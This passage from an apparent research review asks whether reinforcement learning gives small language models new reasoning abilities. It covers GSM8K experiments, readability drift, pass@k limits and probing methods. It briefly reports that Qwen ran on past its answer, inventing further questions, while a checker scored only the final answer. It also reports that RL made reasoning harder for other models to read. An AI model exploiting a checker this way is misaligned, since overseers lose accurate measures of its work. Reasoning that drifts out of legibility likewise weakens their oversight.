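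Researchers trained each of three models (Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B) on GSM8K five times with reinforcement learning and five times with supervised training on worked solutions. To measure readability, they showed other models the first part of a solution without the question and asked them to guess the answer it would reach.

Qwen had little new to learn, because its base model often gave the right answer already. But it then invented further questions, and the checker counted only the last answer. Qwen's accuracy rose from 20% to 79%, and about two thirds of that gain came from learning to stop. Llama rose from 2% to 23% and Gemma from 1% to 12%, and learning to stop explained much less of their gains. As predicted, reinforcement learning made Llama's and Gemma's reasoning harder to follow than supervised training did, while the two methods differed very little for Qwen.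 The result was the same when comparing versions with similar accuracy. After reinforcement learning, different Llama runs were also worse at reading one another's text, as were different Gemma runs, so each run's reasoning seems to have changed in a different way.

It is less certain that Llama and Gemma discovered anything, because Sullivan and Koller did not give the base models many attempts. When scored only on what it wrote before it ran on past its answer, base Llama was already right about 8% of the time. If that were its chance on every problem, it would solve about 93% of them within 32 attempts. The comparison also covers only three models, which differ in more than whether the task was new to them. Qwen, for example, was by far the most accurate.

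The paper also proves that reinforcement learning allows unlimited drift and that limiting drift limits the achievable reward. It defines drift broadly, as the average KL divergence of the model's output from human language. This divergence grows without bound as the model stops producing things that people sometimes write, including wrong answers. A model that solved Ana's problem in perfect English would therefore drift without limit as its probability of answering 31 approached 1. So the theorems do not imply that better reasoning must become unreadable.

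Unusual wording is not a sign of new features either, because a model whose wording drifts may be attaching old features to new words. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* describes a similar case, in which a model came to treat "chicken" as a cue to start reasoning.

### The scale of the evidence

The largest model in these experiments had 32 billion parameters, and most had 8 billion or fewer. The studies with fully controlled pretraining used models with at most 1 billion parameters. Results can change with model size even within that range. In Zhao and colleagues' study, models were pretrained on the same data, but the 150M models usually settled on answering in code and the 1B models in ordinary language.

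None of these experiments tested the far larger reinforcement learning runs behind the leading systems of late 2026, so they cannot establish the limits of those systems. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model would eventually surpass its base model with more training. Sullivan and Koller point out that leading models have solved long-standing mathematical problems, but attributing such a success to reinforcement learning would require knowing how the base model performs with a comparable number of attempts.

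### Why a new ability need not mean a new feature

A model can gain an ability by using old features more reliably, in a different order or at a better time. Bangera and Gupta's results are consistent with this. Between the first and last checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B's reinforcement learning, pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9% on the 128 problems tested this way, while their probes for planted errors stayed equally accurate. However, the rise from 121 to 124 solved problems could easily be noise, and the probes covered only one kind of feature.

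Training can also add new features without giving the model new abilities. Some features may not help with any task, such as one that recognizes the layout of the training prompts. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, the hardest training problems produced the most distinctive features but almost no improvement. Even a useful new feature could leave pass@256 unchanged if the base model already solves the same problems by a slower or less reliable route.

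The invented language of Abdulsalam and colleagues would be a good place to look for both kinds of change. When the trained model contracts "bae" directly to "a", it may compute the intermediate string "bc" internally and apply two rules it already knew, or it may have learned a separate rule for "bae", with a feature that detects this string. A researcher could give the base model and the trained model the same text, probe both for "bc" just before the answer, and replace that intermediate value with another to see whether the answer changes to match. If the trained model's answer does, its new strategy uses the old rules. If the base model also computes "bc" at that point, the intermediate result existed before training too, and training has only taught the model to skip writing it down.
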